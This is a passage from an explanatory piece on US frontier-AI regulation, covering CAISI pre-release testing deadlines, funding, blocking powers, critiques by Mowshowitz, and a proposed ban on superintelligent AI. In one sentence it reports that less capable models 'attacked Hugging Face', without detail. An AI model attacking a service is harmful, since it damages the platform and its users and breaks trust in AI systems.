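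A regulator can also be too weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to meet its deadlines. Google released its four Gemini 4 models within about five weeks. If CAISI tested them one at a time and took three weeks over each, it would need twelve weeks for Google's models alone.

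Reversing the default would keep untested models off the market, but then an underfunded agency could stop the whole industry by falling behind. Congress could instead let the agency extend its deadline once, if it gives a reason, and charge developers fees that cover the testing. The Institute also points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run the tests itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

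Mowshowitz worries that the tests may not constrain developers. Large developers already test their models before release, so a law that only required testing would change little. The power to block a release addresses this in principle, but only if somebody defines which test results trigger it, and Amodei has not specified the thresholds.

Others think the plan does not go nearly far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would leave officials less discretion once they had defined superintelligence, but defining it would raise the same difficulties as setting any other capability threshold. The ban would also not cover less capable models like those that attacked Hugging Face.

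The new Congress convenes in January 2027. President Trump opposes strict rules, so he may block even a modest version of the five principles. Until a law passes, the developers most willing to stop together will have to consult their lawyers before doing so.
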